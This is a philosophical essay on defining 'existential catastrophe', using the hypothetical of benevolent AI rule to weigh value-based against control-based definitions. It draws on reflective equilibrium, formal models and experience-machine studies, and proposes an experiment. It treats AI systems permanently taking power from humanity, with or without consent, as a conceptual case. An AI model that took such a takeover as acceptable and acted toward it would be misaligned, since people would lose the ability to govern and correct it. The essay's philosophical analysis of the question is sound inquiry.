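Ann and Ben may share a concept even though they define it differently. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) defends a theory of meaning that allows this. It holds that a word means the property with the best combination of fit and naturalness. A property fits well if it matches most of what people say using the word, and it is *natural*, roughly, if it is simple and theoretically important. People can then be wrong about what their own words apply to. For example, the ancients used "fish" in the same sense we do, and were wrong when they said that whales were fish.

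The theory gives an uncertain result for "existential catastrophe". Most of the disasters people discuss involve both a large loss of value and a permanent loss of control, so either meaning fits most of what they say. Both also seem fairly simple and important. If neither is clearly the better candidate, there may be no fact about which one the phrase means. Weatherson thinks this is true of "mass" in Newtonian mechanics, where two natural properties are about equally good candidates.

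If one property does fit better, at least one of the definitions is wrong, and a judgement about benevolent AI rule might show which. Weatherson is cautious about such judgements. He points out that the usual argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief needs the extra premise that intuition is trustworthy in Gettier's cases. Intuition is often wrong. Slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and participants in psychological experiments have judged two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone. He doesn't insist that knowledge is justified true belief, but he thinks a simple and systematic theory could be a better guide than the intuition that conflicts with it.

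In his view, a philosophical theory should agree with most of our intuitions, have few unacceptable theoretical consequences (such as making good decisions depend on arbitrary details), pick out something theoretically important, and be simple. A counterexample counts less against a theory if the intuition behind it is weak, or if we can explain why people have that intuition even though it is mistaken. Many people also think that an obscure or fantastic case counts less than an ordinary one.

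By these standards, benevolent AI rule is fairly weak evidence. It is a far-fetched case in which the rulers stay kind forever and use whole galaxies well. Someone who finds it catastrophic could still keep a value-based definition, because it is short and gives a single reason for counting extinction, collapse and permanent dictatorship as catastrophes. The simplest control-based definition is also short, and it covers extinction, which ends human control too. But it leaves out human dictatorships and ruinous futures that people choose for themselves, and each clause added to cover these makes the definition more like a list. Its supporters can still reply that it matters a great deal who decides humanity's future, and that a definition built on this question is theoretically important.

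Turri objects that Weatherson's standards don't even save his example, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Some philosophers define knowledge instead as *genuinely undefeated* justified true belief, which roughly means that no hidden fact undermines the justification. This definition gives the intuitive verdict in the standard Gettier cases. It is a little less simple, but Turri thinks it must be more systematic, because it shows everything the old definition showed about knowledge and also relates knowledge to one more concept, defeat. It therefore does better by Weatherson's standards.

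If Turri is right, someone could improve a value-based definition by adding "or permanently ends human self-government". The new version would match the intuitions of people who find benevolent AI rule catastrophic and would relate existential catastrophe to political freedom. But this seems too easy, because almost any extra condition relates a definition to another concept, so people could keep adding conditions until the definition became too complicated. Turri's objection is more convincing when the added condition explains something. Mary's mistake about the man in the chair helps explain why she doesn't know that her husband is home, but a clause added to fit one case doesn't explain that case.

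Weatherson takes more seriously another objection, which he credits to the philosopher Peter Klein. Gettier's cases may show that justified true belief was never a natural category. Some beliefs are justified, in a sense, because they are true, while others are justified and also happen to be true. If the definition merely groups these together, there is little reason to keep it when our intuitions count against it. Weatherson finds this argument at least initially compelling, and says we should be using counterexamples in this kind of way.

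Ann could use benevolent AI rule in this way against Ben, by saying that "permanent loss of human control" lumps together takeovers that ruin the future and takeovers that don't, which have little in common that matters. Ben could reply that "large loss of value" lumps together ruin that people suffer under a tyrant and ruin that they freely choose. Each would rely on a view about which similarities between events matter, and they can't get that view from the conflict between their definitions.

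### How Greaves uses imagined cases

Greaves also tests definitions of existential catastrophe against imagined cases, but she doesn't reject a definition just because it leads to an odd verdict. She wants definitions that are plausibly useful, and warns that her arguments for preferring one to another are often far from conclusive. In two cases, she explicitly considers whether the odd verdict would lead people to use their resources badly.

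One of these tests a definition based on the value that an event actually destroys. You help someone cross the road. This changes who is later born, and as a result a permanent totalitarian regime takes over the world a century later. By this definition, your help was an existential catastrophe, because it brought about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves calls this verdict "arguably a little strange", but thinks it may be correct, because nothing problematic follows from it. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster, so the verdict gives nobody a reason to spend money on preventing such help.

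Greaves considers two ways to avoid the verdict. The first is to count only the harm within the event itself. This would include the deaths in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as part of the tsunami, but not the dictatorship as part of your walk across the road. However, it would also exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the loss from an early extinction or a permanent dictatorship is spread over the whole future. The second is to count only losses that follow fairly predictably from the event. She thinks it may then be more natural just to use expected value. Her intuition gives her some reason to change the definition, but she still regards the original as reasonable.

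The verdict on the road crossing is harmless because nobody can act on it. People could act on a verdict about benevolent AI rule, because they can foresee that handing over power permanently would end human control. If they classed such rule as an existential catastrophe, they might spend a lot of money on preventing it. Whether they would be wasting the money depends partly on how bad they think such rule would be.

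Greaves also discusses *secret lock-in*, a case in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes most people's lives grim. They organize a resistance and hope to win, but powerful AI technology has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Greaves then supposes that humanity finds out, and uses the discovery to test a definition based on conditioning. Updating on such terrible news would sharply lower expected value, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe under that definition. Intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover, and people only learn about it through the discovery.

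Greaves says one could reasonably resist this intuition. Calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't misdirect resources, because people probably can't make it less likely without also reducing their chance of getting good news about whether the regime is permanent. She still prefers a definition that fits the intuition, and counterfactual imaging provides one. Making people find evidence of a lock-in wouldn't cause a lock-in, so under that definition the discovery doesn't worsen humanity's prospects. She relies on intuition here only after finding that neither verdict would misdirect resources.

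She relies more heavily on intuition in the case of the *dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a regime with a 1% chance of being overthrown. She uses this case against the most literal reading of "potential", because she thinks such a small chance isn't enough to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. She doesn't mention resources there. But later, when she considers what to say if the unlikely escape succeeds, she remarks that avoiding the takeover was still worth almost any sacrifice, given the evidence available at the time. This seems a stronger reason to reject that reading than the intuition alone, because people who relied on it would have seen no existential catastrophe to prevent.

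The remaining case, *short-lived astronomical suffering*, tests expected-value definitions that don't require the loss to be permanent. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates more people than the expected total from 2200 onward, and their lives consist entirely of torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in human extinction, so under these definitions this would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests excluding such cases by requiring a permanent loss. The loss is permanent in one sense, since nothing can undo the torture, but she counts it as temporary because the future from 2200 onward is as good as it would have been anyway.

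In this case Greaves is willing to exclude an event that could be as bad as extinction, the sadist's act, because none of the dangers people actually worry about involve a huge but brief spike of suffering. A narrower definition keeps attention on those dangers and tells people more about them, but it is less simple and applies to fewer cases. She doesn't appeal to an intuition that the sadist's act isn't a catastrophe, or to a danger of misdirecting resources. Ben could defend his definition in a similar way. Even if he agreed that benevolent AI rule would be far less bad than extinction, he could still call it an existential catastrophe, on the grounds that it is too unlikely to be worth complicating the definition for.

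## Testing the definitions by reflective equilibrium

Greaves weighs verdicts on imagined cases against simplicity and usefulness. Philosophers call a more systematic version of this procedure *reflective equilibrium*. They look for the definition and set of verdicts that fit together best, and may revise either.

### Rules, judgements and background theories

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies rules of inference. He answered that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Once the rules and the inferences agree, they support each other.

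John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought we should start from considered judgements, a notion he had already used in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgements we make when we are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. They can be about particular cases or general principles. They are provisional, so we may have to give up any of them later.

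Rawls also wanted to leave out judgements that we make with hesitation. This might exclude judgements about benevolent AI rule, because many people are unsure about it. Joseph Raz objected that if we have little confidence in a judgement, we will probably give it up during reflection anyway, so we needn't exclude it beforehand. Raz's advice seems better here, because a test that leaves out benevolent AI rule can't help resolve the dispute about it.

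In a *narrow* equilibrium, people only tidy up their judgements and find principles to match. In a *wide* one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about, for example, human psychology or what makes a person free. Norman Daniels, who worked out the wide version in 1979, required that background theories have some independent support. If someone believes that freedom means having no master only because benevolent AI rule strikes them as a catastrophe, that theory adds no support to the judgement they started with.

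### Why an improbable case can be evidence

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) describe each case by a string of answers to yes-or-no questions. We can do the same by asking whether humans keep control and whether the future is good. Human extinction is NN (no to both questions), and a flourishing, self-governing world is YY. Someone who had considered only NN and YY cases could explain all their verdicts equally well by control or by value. The two explanations predict different verdicts only in mixed cases, such as benevolent AI rule (NY) or a ruinous future that people choose for themselves (YN).

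Daniels had a related worry, that a principle might match our judgements by accident, as a generalization in science can fit every observation so far without being a law. He wanted to check such principles against background theories. Michael DePaul replied that considering enough cases might serve the same purpose. But the cases have to include some where the two definitions give different results. A thousand more disasters that destroy both control and value would give us no reason to prefer either definition.

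The case can serve this purpose even if it never happens. Similarly, physicists drop a feather and a hammer in a vacuum, which is rare in daily life, because they can't separate the effects of gravity and drag in ordinary air. The comparison holds only if people judge the case as described. If they can't help suspecting that the AI rulers will turn cruel, they are judging an NN case instead.

### A formal model of the adjustment

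Goodman and Rawls didn't say how much fit is enough, or how to choose when a simpler principle would cost us a judgement. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, fill this gap with a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, along with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. A *theory* is a set of principles from the same list, and its *content* is everything that follows from them. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

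- *Account* is high if the theory entails what the person accepts and little else.
- *Systematicity* is high if a few principles entail many sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is high if the person still accepts what they accepted at the start.

The total score is a weighted sum, Z = w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>S</sub>S + w<sub>F</sub>F, where the weights add up to 1 and

A = 1 − (a/N)²  S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²  F = 1 − (f/N)²

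N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. To get *a*, we add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. The theory has *k* principles and *m* sentences in its content, and *f* is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Because of the squares, the first misfit counts for little and later ones count for more.

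The person alternates between picking the theory that scores highest given their commitments and picking the commitments that score highest given that theory, and stops when neither step changes anything. The process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a *full* equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory entails all of the commitments and nothing else.

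In one of their examples, two principles contradict each other. The person starts with five consistent commitments, but each principle entails only three of them and contradicts a fourth. In the simulation, the person first adopts one principle and adds a leftover commitment as a second principle. They then drop the leftover commitment from the theory, because the theory is simpler without it, and finally stop believing it. If a random choice at the start had gone the other way, they would have ended up with the other principle and an equally good score.

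### What each definition costs

Suppose that someone starts with four judgements about existential catastrophe:

1. Human extinction is an existential catastrophe.
2. So is a worthless future in which AI systems keep some humans alive, as people keep pandas in a reserve.
3. Benevolent AI rule is not an existential catastrophe.
4. The permanent loss of self-government is grave in itself, apart from its effects on how people live.

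Both definitions fit the first two judgements. Anyone who adopts a control-based definition has to give up the third. With a value-based definition, the result depends on what they think self-government is worth:

| Starting judgement | Value-based, only welfare counts | Value-based, self-government is 30% of the value | Control-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction is a catastrophe | Keep | Keep | Keep |
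| 2. The panda reserve is a catastrophe | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 3. Benevolent AI rule is not | Keep | Keep | Give up |
| 4. Losing self-government is grave in itself | Give up | Keep | Keep |

In the middle column, benevolent AI rule destroys 37% of the future's value, if we assume as before that the future was secure and that everything other than self-government keeps 90% of its value. That loss is grave but below a 50% threshold, so this person can keep all four judgements. They still need a reason for valuing self-government at 30%, though. If they chose that figure because it gives the verdicts they wanted, it fails Daniels's requirement of independent support. And if they came to think that self-government was worth more than about 44%, they would have to give up the third judgement.

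We can put the two outer columns into the model. The topic consists of six sentences, the two definitions and the four judgements. With the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), each definition starts at a score of 0.975. A theory that just lists the four judgements as separate principles scores 0.86, so the person adopts a definition. Reversing the one judgement that conflicts with that definition then raises the score to 0.997. The two definitions tie exactly, and no other combination scores higher.

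The definitions tie because each conflicts with one judgement and the model treats all judgements as equally firm. People are much surer about extinction than about benevolent AI rule, and Beisbart and colleagues say that it would be easy to add weights to reflect such differences. Someone would then lean towards the control-based definition if they were less sure of the third judgement than of the fourth, and towards the value-based one if the reverse were true.

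### Two stable positions

Background theories can also break the tie. Beisbart and colleagues suggest including them among the fixed arguments, so that no commitment can conflict with them.

Welfarism rules out the fourth judgement, but a welfarist can explain why that judgement seemed right. Nearly everyone in history who permanently lost self-government was worse off as a result, so we learned to dread the loss itself. The welfarist keeps a value-based definition and the verdict that benevolent AI rule is not a catastrophe. This position is stable because the theory fits every remaining judgement and explains why the rejected one seemed right.

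Someone who believes in freedom as non-domination, as Pettit and Sparrow do, gives up the third judgement instead. They can say it seemed right because the description of benevolent AI rule mentions long and satisfying lives, which makes it easy to forget that the people living them have masters. This position is also stable. Their theory passes Daniels's test because its support comes from judgements about slaves with gentle masters and colonies under mild empires, and people held those judgements long before anyone thought about AI.

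Valuing non-domination doesn't lead directly to a control-based definition, which counts it as a catastrophe even when benevolent AI systems take power from a world dictator. Someone who values non-domination should find this odd, since nearly everyone had a master before the takeover and has one afterwards. They object to people being at someone's mercy, and people can be at the mercy of a human as easily as of a machine, so they have a reason to change the definition.

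### A revised definition

Under one revised definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it destroys a large fraction of the future's value, which covers human dictatorships and freely made choices that ruin the future. The second is that it permanently ends human control, and either someone imposes this on humanity or the new rulers could use their power against human interests. This covers takeovers that leave people well off but at the rulers' mercy.

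The definition gives no single verdict on benevolent AI rule, because the case leaves open whether humanity agreed to it. If the AI systems seized power against humanity's will, it was a catastrophe. If humanity voted to hand over power, the verdict depends on the word "could", which has at least three possible meanings:

- *The rulers have the power to harm people.* Rulers whom nobody can remove always have this power, as Sparrow argues. Benevolent AI rule is then always a catastrophe, as it is under a control-based definition.
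- *There is a real chance that the rulers will harm people.* The case rules this out. But a value-based definition that uses expected value already counts such a chance, so this clause adds little.
- *No effective rules prevent the rulers from harming people.* The verdict then depends on institutions. Rule under a public constitution that other AI systems enforce is not a catastrophe, but rule that depends on the rulers' good nature is.

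The clause adds something only if it has the third meaning, which matches the view of republicans who think reliable rules are enough to end domination.

The word "impose" causes similar trouble. If a handover of power is imposed on everyone who had no vote, every permanent handover is imposed on later generations, and the revised definition again gives the same result as the control-based one. To avoid this, supporters of the revised definition have to say that the people alive at the time can consent on behalf of all their descendants. Parents and voters make irreversible choices for people who aren't born yet, but few of those choices bind everyone permanently.

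The revised definition fits all four starting judgements if the terms are given the right meanings and the third judgement is about a handover that people voted for and that enforced rules constrain. It would then get a perfect score of 1 in the model, but only because the model counts principles without accounting for how complicated each one is. A definition that joined unrelated conditions into one long sentence could get the same score. Beisbart and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest excluding complicated principles from the list.

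It seems fairer to count the revised definition as two principles, one about value and one about control. Compare it with a simple definition that costs the person one starting judgement, and suppose that each theory settles every sentence in the topic. After adjustment, the scores are:

simple definition: 1 − w<sub>F</sub>/N²  revised definition: 1 − w<sub>S</sub>/N²

The revised definition wins only if faithfulness has more weight than systematicity, so it loses with the weights above (0.10 for faithfulness and 0.55 for systematicity). The person with the 30% figure is in much the same position if we count the figure as a second principle, because they too keep every judgement by making their theory more complicated.

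So whether to accept the revised definition depends largely on how much simplicity is worth compared with keeping what we first thought. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic, or are up to each person. They say the results could seem rather arbitrary if each person chooses the weights.

### Whether the method is too conservative

Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer have long complained that reflective equilibrium mostly preserves the views people begin with, including their prejudices. If the judgement about self-government is just a habit from a time when all rulers were human, the method might refine a judgement that it should discard.

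Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests this reply by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures in 11,250 simulated set-ups. One procedure keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise drops one at random. The other finds the smallest set of principles behind the starting commitments and changes the commitments only to fit those principles. The model did better than these procedures only for some weights, generally those that favored account and systematicity.

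The critics are right under some other weights. The *Summary* of a later technical report on the model describes variants in which misfits aren't squared. In these variants, if faithfulness has more weight than account, the highest-scoring positions never drop or reverse a starting commitment. A person with those priorities would keep all four judgements about existential catastrophe even if the theory contradicted them. The revised definition appeals most to people who give faithfulness a lot of weight, who are also the most open to the charge of conservatism.

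### Whether the result depends on where people start

The welfarist and the believer in non-domination started with the same four judgements and ended up with different definitions. Critics think this kind of disagreement makes reflective equilibrium too weak to justify anything. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) argue that a good method should bring careful people closer to agreement over time, and that reflective equilibrium may not.

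In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the model 26,000 times on random topics of seven sentences, with two random sets of starting commitments for each topic. About half of the runs reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those reached only one. But when both sets of starting commitments for a topic led to exactly one equilibrium each, the two equilibria were the same in only 27% of pairs.

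People did move closer together in a weaker sense. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibrium, only 7% began with compatible commitments, but 31% reached compatible equilibria. Freivogel attributes this to systematicity, because few simple theories have many consequences, so people who look for one have fewer ways to disagree.

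He also examined the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify any view. A topic of seven sentences allows 2,186 starting points, but the runs typically ended in only about 22 equilibria. Still, in every topic he tried, each sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. So even if there are few stable views about benevolent AI rule, they may include both the view that it is an existential catastrophe and the view that it is not.

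Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results are worse for the method. In their model, ten simulated people consider cases one at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, they can suppress the intuition, change the principle, make it more or less strict, or put the case aside. If they start with different principles, they reach nearly ten different equilibria. Even people who start with the same principle and the same intuitions often reach different equilibria, because each conflict gives them another choice. They usually agree only if they also consider the cases in the same order, resolve conflicts in the same way, and rank the features of cases alike.

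Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing the two models directly. Unlike the other model, theirs gives simulated people no credit for simple theories, which seems relevant. Neither model lets people talk to each other, and seven random sentences are very different from a real moral argument. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, the technical report, found results so dependent on the set-up that it drew no general conclusion about how well any variant performs.

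Thomas Scanlon's reply to the objection doesn't depend on people reaching the same equilibrium. He says that two people who reach different equilibria should find where their reasoning diverged, and each should ask whether the other made the better choice there. The welfarist and the believer in non-domination diverged over whether having a master is bad in itself. They can keep arguing about that using cases that don't involve AI, such as slaves whose masters never mistreat them. Scanlon thinks that if neither finds a mistake, both views may be equally justified. He regards this as pluralism rather than relativism, because the claim that two views are equally well supported can itself be objective.

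This reply undermines the use of benevolent AI rule as a counterexample. If both positions are justified, the case refutes neither definition, but it does show which judgement each side has to give up.

### Whether coherence is enough

A set of beliefs can fit together and still be false. Kelly and McGrath give the example of someone who judges, calmly and confidently, that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgement, and the person could find principles to match it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgements they are justified in holding.

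Defenders of the method mostly reject this restriction. We would need a theory of justification to decide in advance which judgements are justified, and reflection was supposed to help us choose one. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can secure reasonable commitments without strongly filtering judgements at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the committed random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. Such a scientist could follow every procedure and still reach absurd conclusions, but few people blame scientific method for that. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that nobody has managed to derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgement in some form.

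The objection doesn't apply to part of the disagreement about existential catastrophe. If the phrase has no settled meaning in the disputed case, no definition is the true one, and people can reasonably ask only for one that fits their other views. But the fourth judgement and the welfarism that conflicts with it are claims about what is worth caring about, and a person could be wrong about that even if all their beliefs fitted together. The objection is therefore strongest where the two conflict, and the answer to it depends on whether people's judgements about having a kind and permanent master deserve any initial trust.

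## How far judgements about benevolent AI rule can be trusted

If someone's starting judgements are unreliable, making them fit together won't make them much more reliable. Nobody has ever lived under rulers who were certain to stay kind, so a verdict on benevolent AI rule can't come from experience. Such a verdict may reflect a real concern for self-government, but it may also reflect a habit of distrusting rulers or a preference for how things are now.

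### Judging unusual cases

The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), argues that people judge poorly when a case is unusual, when it separates features that normally go together, or when its details distract from the question. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about most of the cases they argue over. Benevolent AI rule is an obvious candidate for this suspicion because it separates unlimited power from the abuse of power, which have usually gone together in history.

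People's intuitions about existential risk can mislead them even when a correct answer exists. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide resources among several of these risks. Humanity must survive all of them, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each. People can check a decision about resources against that calculation, but they have no similar check for a judgement about benevolent AI rule, so a mistake there would be harder to notice.

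Defenders of unusual cases reply that only such cases can separate human control from the value of the future. But this works only if readers judge the case as written, including the parts they find hard to believe.

### How a doubt can look like a value

The hardest parts of benevolent AI rule to believe are probably that the rulers are kind and that they will stay kind. A reader can say they accept both assumptions and still react to the chance that they are false.

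In the earlier illustration, the future was worth 100 before the takeover and 90 under kind AI rulers. Suppose it is worth 0 if the rulers turn cruel. A welfarist who fully accepts the description sees a loss of 10%. But suppose they can't help giving some probability *q* to cruelty. The expected value under AI rule is then 90(1 − *q*), and the loss, as a share of the original 100, is

0.1 + 0.9*q*

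The same formula applies to someone who trusts the rulers completely but thinks that self-government makes up a share *q* of the future's value. With *q* at 50%, both people put the loss at 55%, and both call benevolent AI rule an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%. But the welfarist doesn't value self-government in itself, and the welfarist's verdict is a sensible response to a different case, in which the rulers might turn cruel.

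If cruel rule would be worse than extinction, smaller doubts are enough to push the loss past the 50% threshold. If cruel rule had a value of −100, the loss would be 0.1 + 1.9*q*, which would pass the threshold at a doubt of about 21%.

### Refusing a perfect machine

Researchers have studied this kind of problem in experiments on the experience machine, a thought experiment Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they feel completely real. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers long took this to refute hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. Benevolent AI rule is a similar case, because readers are told that life goes well in most respects but lacks one thing, and they have to judge how much is lost.

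*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a test of seven versions of the thought experiment on first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one version and gave a reason for their choice. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with its description, such as a worry that it might malfunction. Weijers grants that the reasons people write down may not be their real ones, so a third is only a rough estimate.

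If readers resist the description of benevolent AI rule as often, many who call it a catastrophe are really judging rulers who might turn cruel. Films may make this worse. *The Matrix* presents a similar choice between reality and comfort, but its machines have enslaved humanity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this introduces a wish not to be exploited, which Nozick's question wasn't about. Readers may well think of the same film when they read about AI rulers.

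Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people's judgements much more reliable, though some philosophers think trained people's judgements should count for more. Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across different versions of the experience machine. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople rejected part of the description or added to it.

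### Reversing the starting point

People may also refuse the machine because they prefer to keep whatever life they already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave for a less pleasant life in reality. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality so highly, many more should have left. De Brigard attributed the result to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

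The result is weaker than it looks. As Weijers points out, De Brigard didn't give any of the students Nozick's own version, so the comparison with 84% is across different groups and experiments. The reversed case also treats relationships differently from Nozick's, and people can have good reasons not to leave the people they know.

Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half of his time in a machine. This time 55% chose the machine, compared with at most 16% in Nozick's version. This large change combines the effect of choosing for someone else with the effect of the stranger's history. An earlier experiment by Weijers separated the two. When the stranger had no history in the machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought he should connect, compared with 75 of 124 (60%) when he had one. The history alone therefore raised support for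 connecting by about 12 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

A change of wording between these experiments bears more directly on self-government. The earlier description said the stranger still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, while the later one said he only felt as if he did. Support for connecting him was 60% with real autonomy and 55% with illusory autonomy. The groups had 124 and 77 students, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The results therefore give no sign that losing autonomy was people's main objection, though they concern one person's autonomy rather than a civilization's.

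We can apply the same reversal to benevolent AI rule. Suppose that humanity has lived under kind AI systems for 300 years, and the systems make a one-time offer to hand power back. People would then govern themselves, but their lives would be somewhat shorter and less happy. Anyone who calls the original takeover a catastrophe should be strongly inclined to accept. If they would refuse, their original judgement may have reflected a preference for the status quo. A republican could reply that people who grow up with a master may learn not to want freedom. That might explain why the people in the story would refuse, but not why a reader who has never lived under AI rule would refuse on their behalf.

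### Why a preference isn't enough

To avoid these problems, Crisp and Lin each compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one in reality and one in an experience machine. Nobody has to plug in or unplug, and no malfunction can make either life less pleasant. When Rowland put a comparison like this to participants in 2017, more than 90% said that a stranger should choose the real life. However, Rowland did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good.

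Another difficulty is the *freebie problem*. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. If two lives are equally pleasant, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the real one, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. Their choice shows that reality might matter, but not how much.

The same thing would happen if people compared benevolent AI rule with an equally happy world governed by humans. Even someone who thought self-government was worth only 1% of the future's value would choose the human world, but they would deny that losing self-government was anywhere near a catastrophe. To learn how much people value self-government, we have to ask what they would give up to keep it.

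*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents an experimental method for separating the value people put on a decision right from the value of what it gets them. The large majority of subjects valued decision rights for their own sake. This counts against a welfarist who says people want control only because they fear what others would do with it.

People's desire to make their own decisions is weak evidence for judgements about the future of civilization. In an election with a hundred million voters, each voter already has almost no say, so a person who wants to make their own decisions loses little of that when elections end. Under benevolent AI rule, humanity loses collective control, which people may value much more or much less than their own choices. A welfarist can also count people's enjoyment of deciding things as part of their welfare.

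### What people think extinction destroys

Value-based definitions rest on Parfit's judgement that the loss of the whole future makes extinction far worse than a disaster that humanity survives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether other people share this judgement. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Participants who chose the last two judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

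Some participants also read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Others read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Group | No extra text | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
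| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |
| People committed to reducing existential risk | 86% | not tested | 95% |

The study had 1,251 participants in the UK and 855 in the US, spread over five conditions. In one condition, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, and 44% of the UK group and 35% of the US group found their extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering, and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it.

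Participants who read about a wonderful future did take it into account, which is some comfort to defenders of unusual cases. It also suggests that the quality of the future matters to people, as a value-based definition requires. But the quality of the future wasn't the only thing that changed, because the text about the very good future also guaranteed that humanity would recover after 80% had died and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The text didn't mention who would govern, so the experiment didn't test whether people would still consider the future wonderful if AI systems were in charge.

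The 71 specialists in the last row of the table had named existential risk as their most important cause, and many may have done so because they already agreed with Parfit. Near-universal agreement within a field can therefore be misleading, because the field may have attracted people who already held that view.

Readers also fill in what a description leaves out. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that most participants assumed extinction would involve a catastrophic event with a great deal of suffering. Participants' answers depended heavily on the form of the question, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between definitions. In one US sample of 185 people, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another US sample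 of 251 ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth on average, below law and order.

According to the Legal Priorities Project, the research group where Martínez and Winter worked, their paper *The ordinary meaning of existential risk* examines how people ordinarily understand and use the term, and how this might inform lawmakers. Such evidence can help show which definition fits ordinary usage, but not whether a future under kind AI rulers would be a great loss.

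### An experiment on the case itself

None of these experiments tested participants' judgements about benevolent AI rule. A new experiment could do so by adapting Schubert and colleagues' question. Participants would consider a future in which humans govern themselves (A), an equally happy one in which AI systems govern (B), and painless extinction (C). They would say whether the difference between A and B was greater than, smaller than or the same as the difference between B and C.

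This question happens to match Greaves's test with α at 50%. If A is further from B than B is from C, then AI rule loses more than half of what extinction loses. Participants would judge by their values without having to know what "existential catastrophe" means. The freebie problem wouldn't arise, because a slight preference for A wouldn't be enough to meet the 50% threshold.

The description of B would vary in four ways:

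| Feature | The two versions | What a difference in answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The AI systems can never turn cruel, or they have been kind so far | Fear of what the rulers might do affects the verdict |
| Permanence | Nobody can ever remove them, or a majority vote can | People object to losing the final say, beyond any dislike of AI government |
| Consent | Humanity voted to hand over power, or the AI systems seized it | The way the rulers gained power matters |
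| Exit | People may leave and found a self-governing settlement, or they may not | A way out for individuals makes up for some of the loss |

This gives 16 versions, and each participant would read one and then estimate the chance that the rulers will ever harm people. Someone who has read that the AI systems can never turn cruel may still answer 40%, in which case their verdict is weak evidence of how much they value self-government. The researchers could look separately at people who answer close to zero, but people who trust the rulers completely may also care less about control to begin with.

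With about 800 participants, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a feature that raised the share of people giving a particular answer from 50% to 60%. They would need about four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size between two features, for example if permanence mattered only when nobody had consented.

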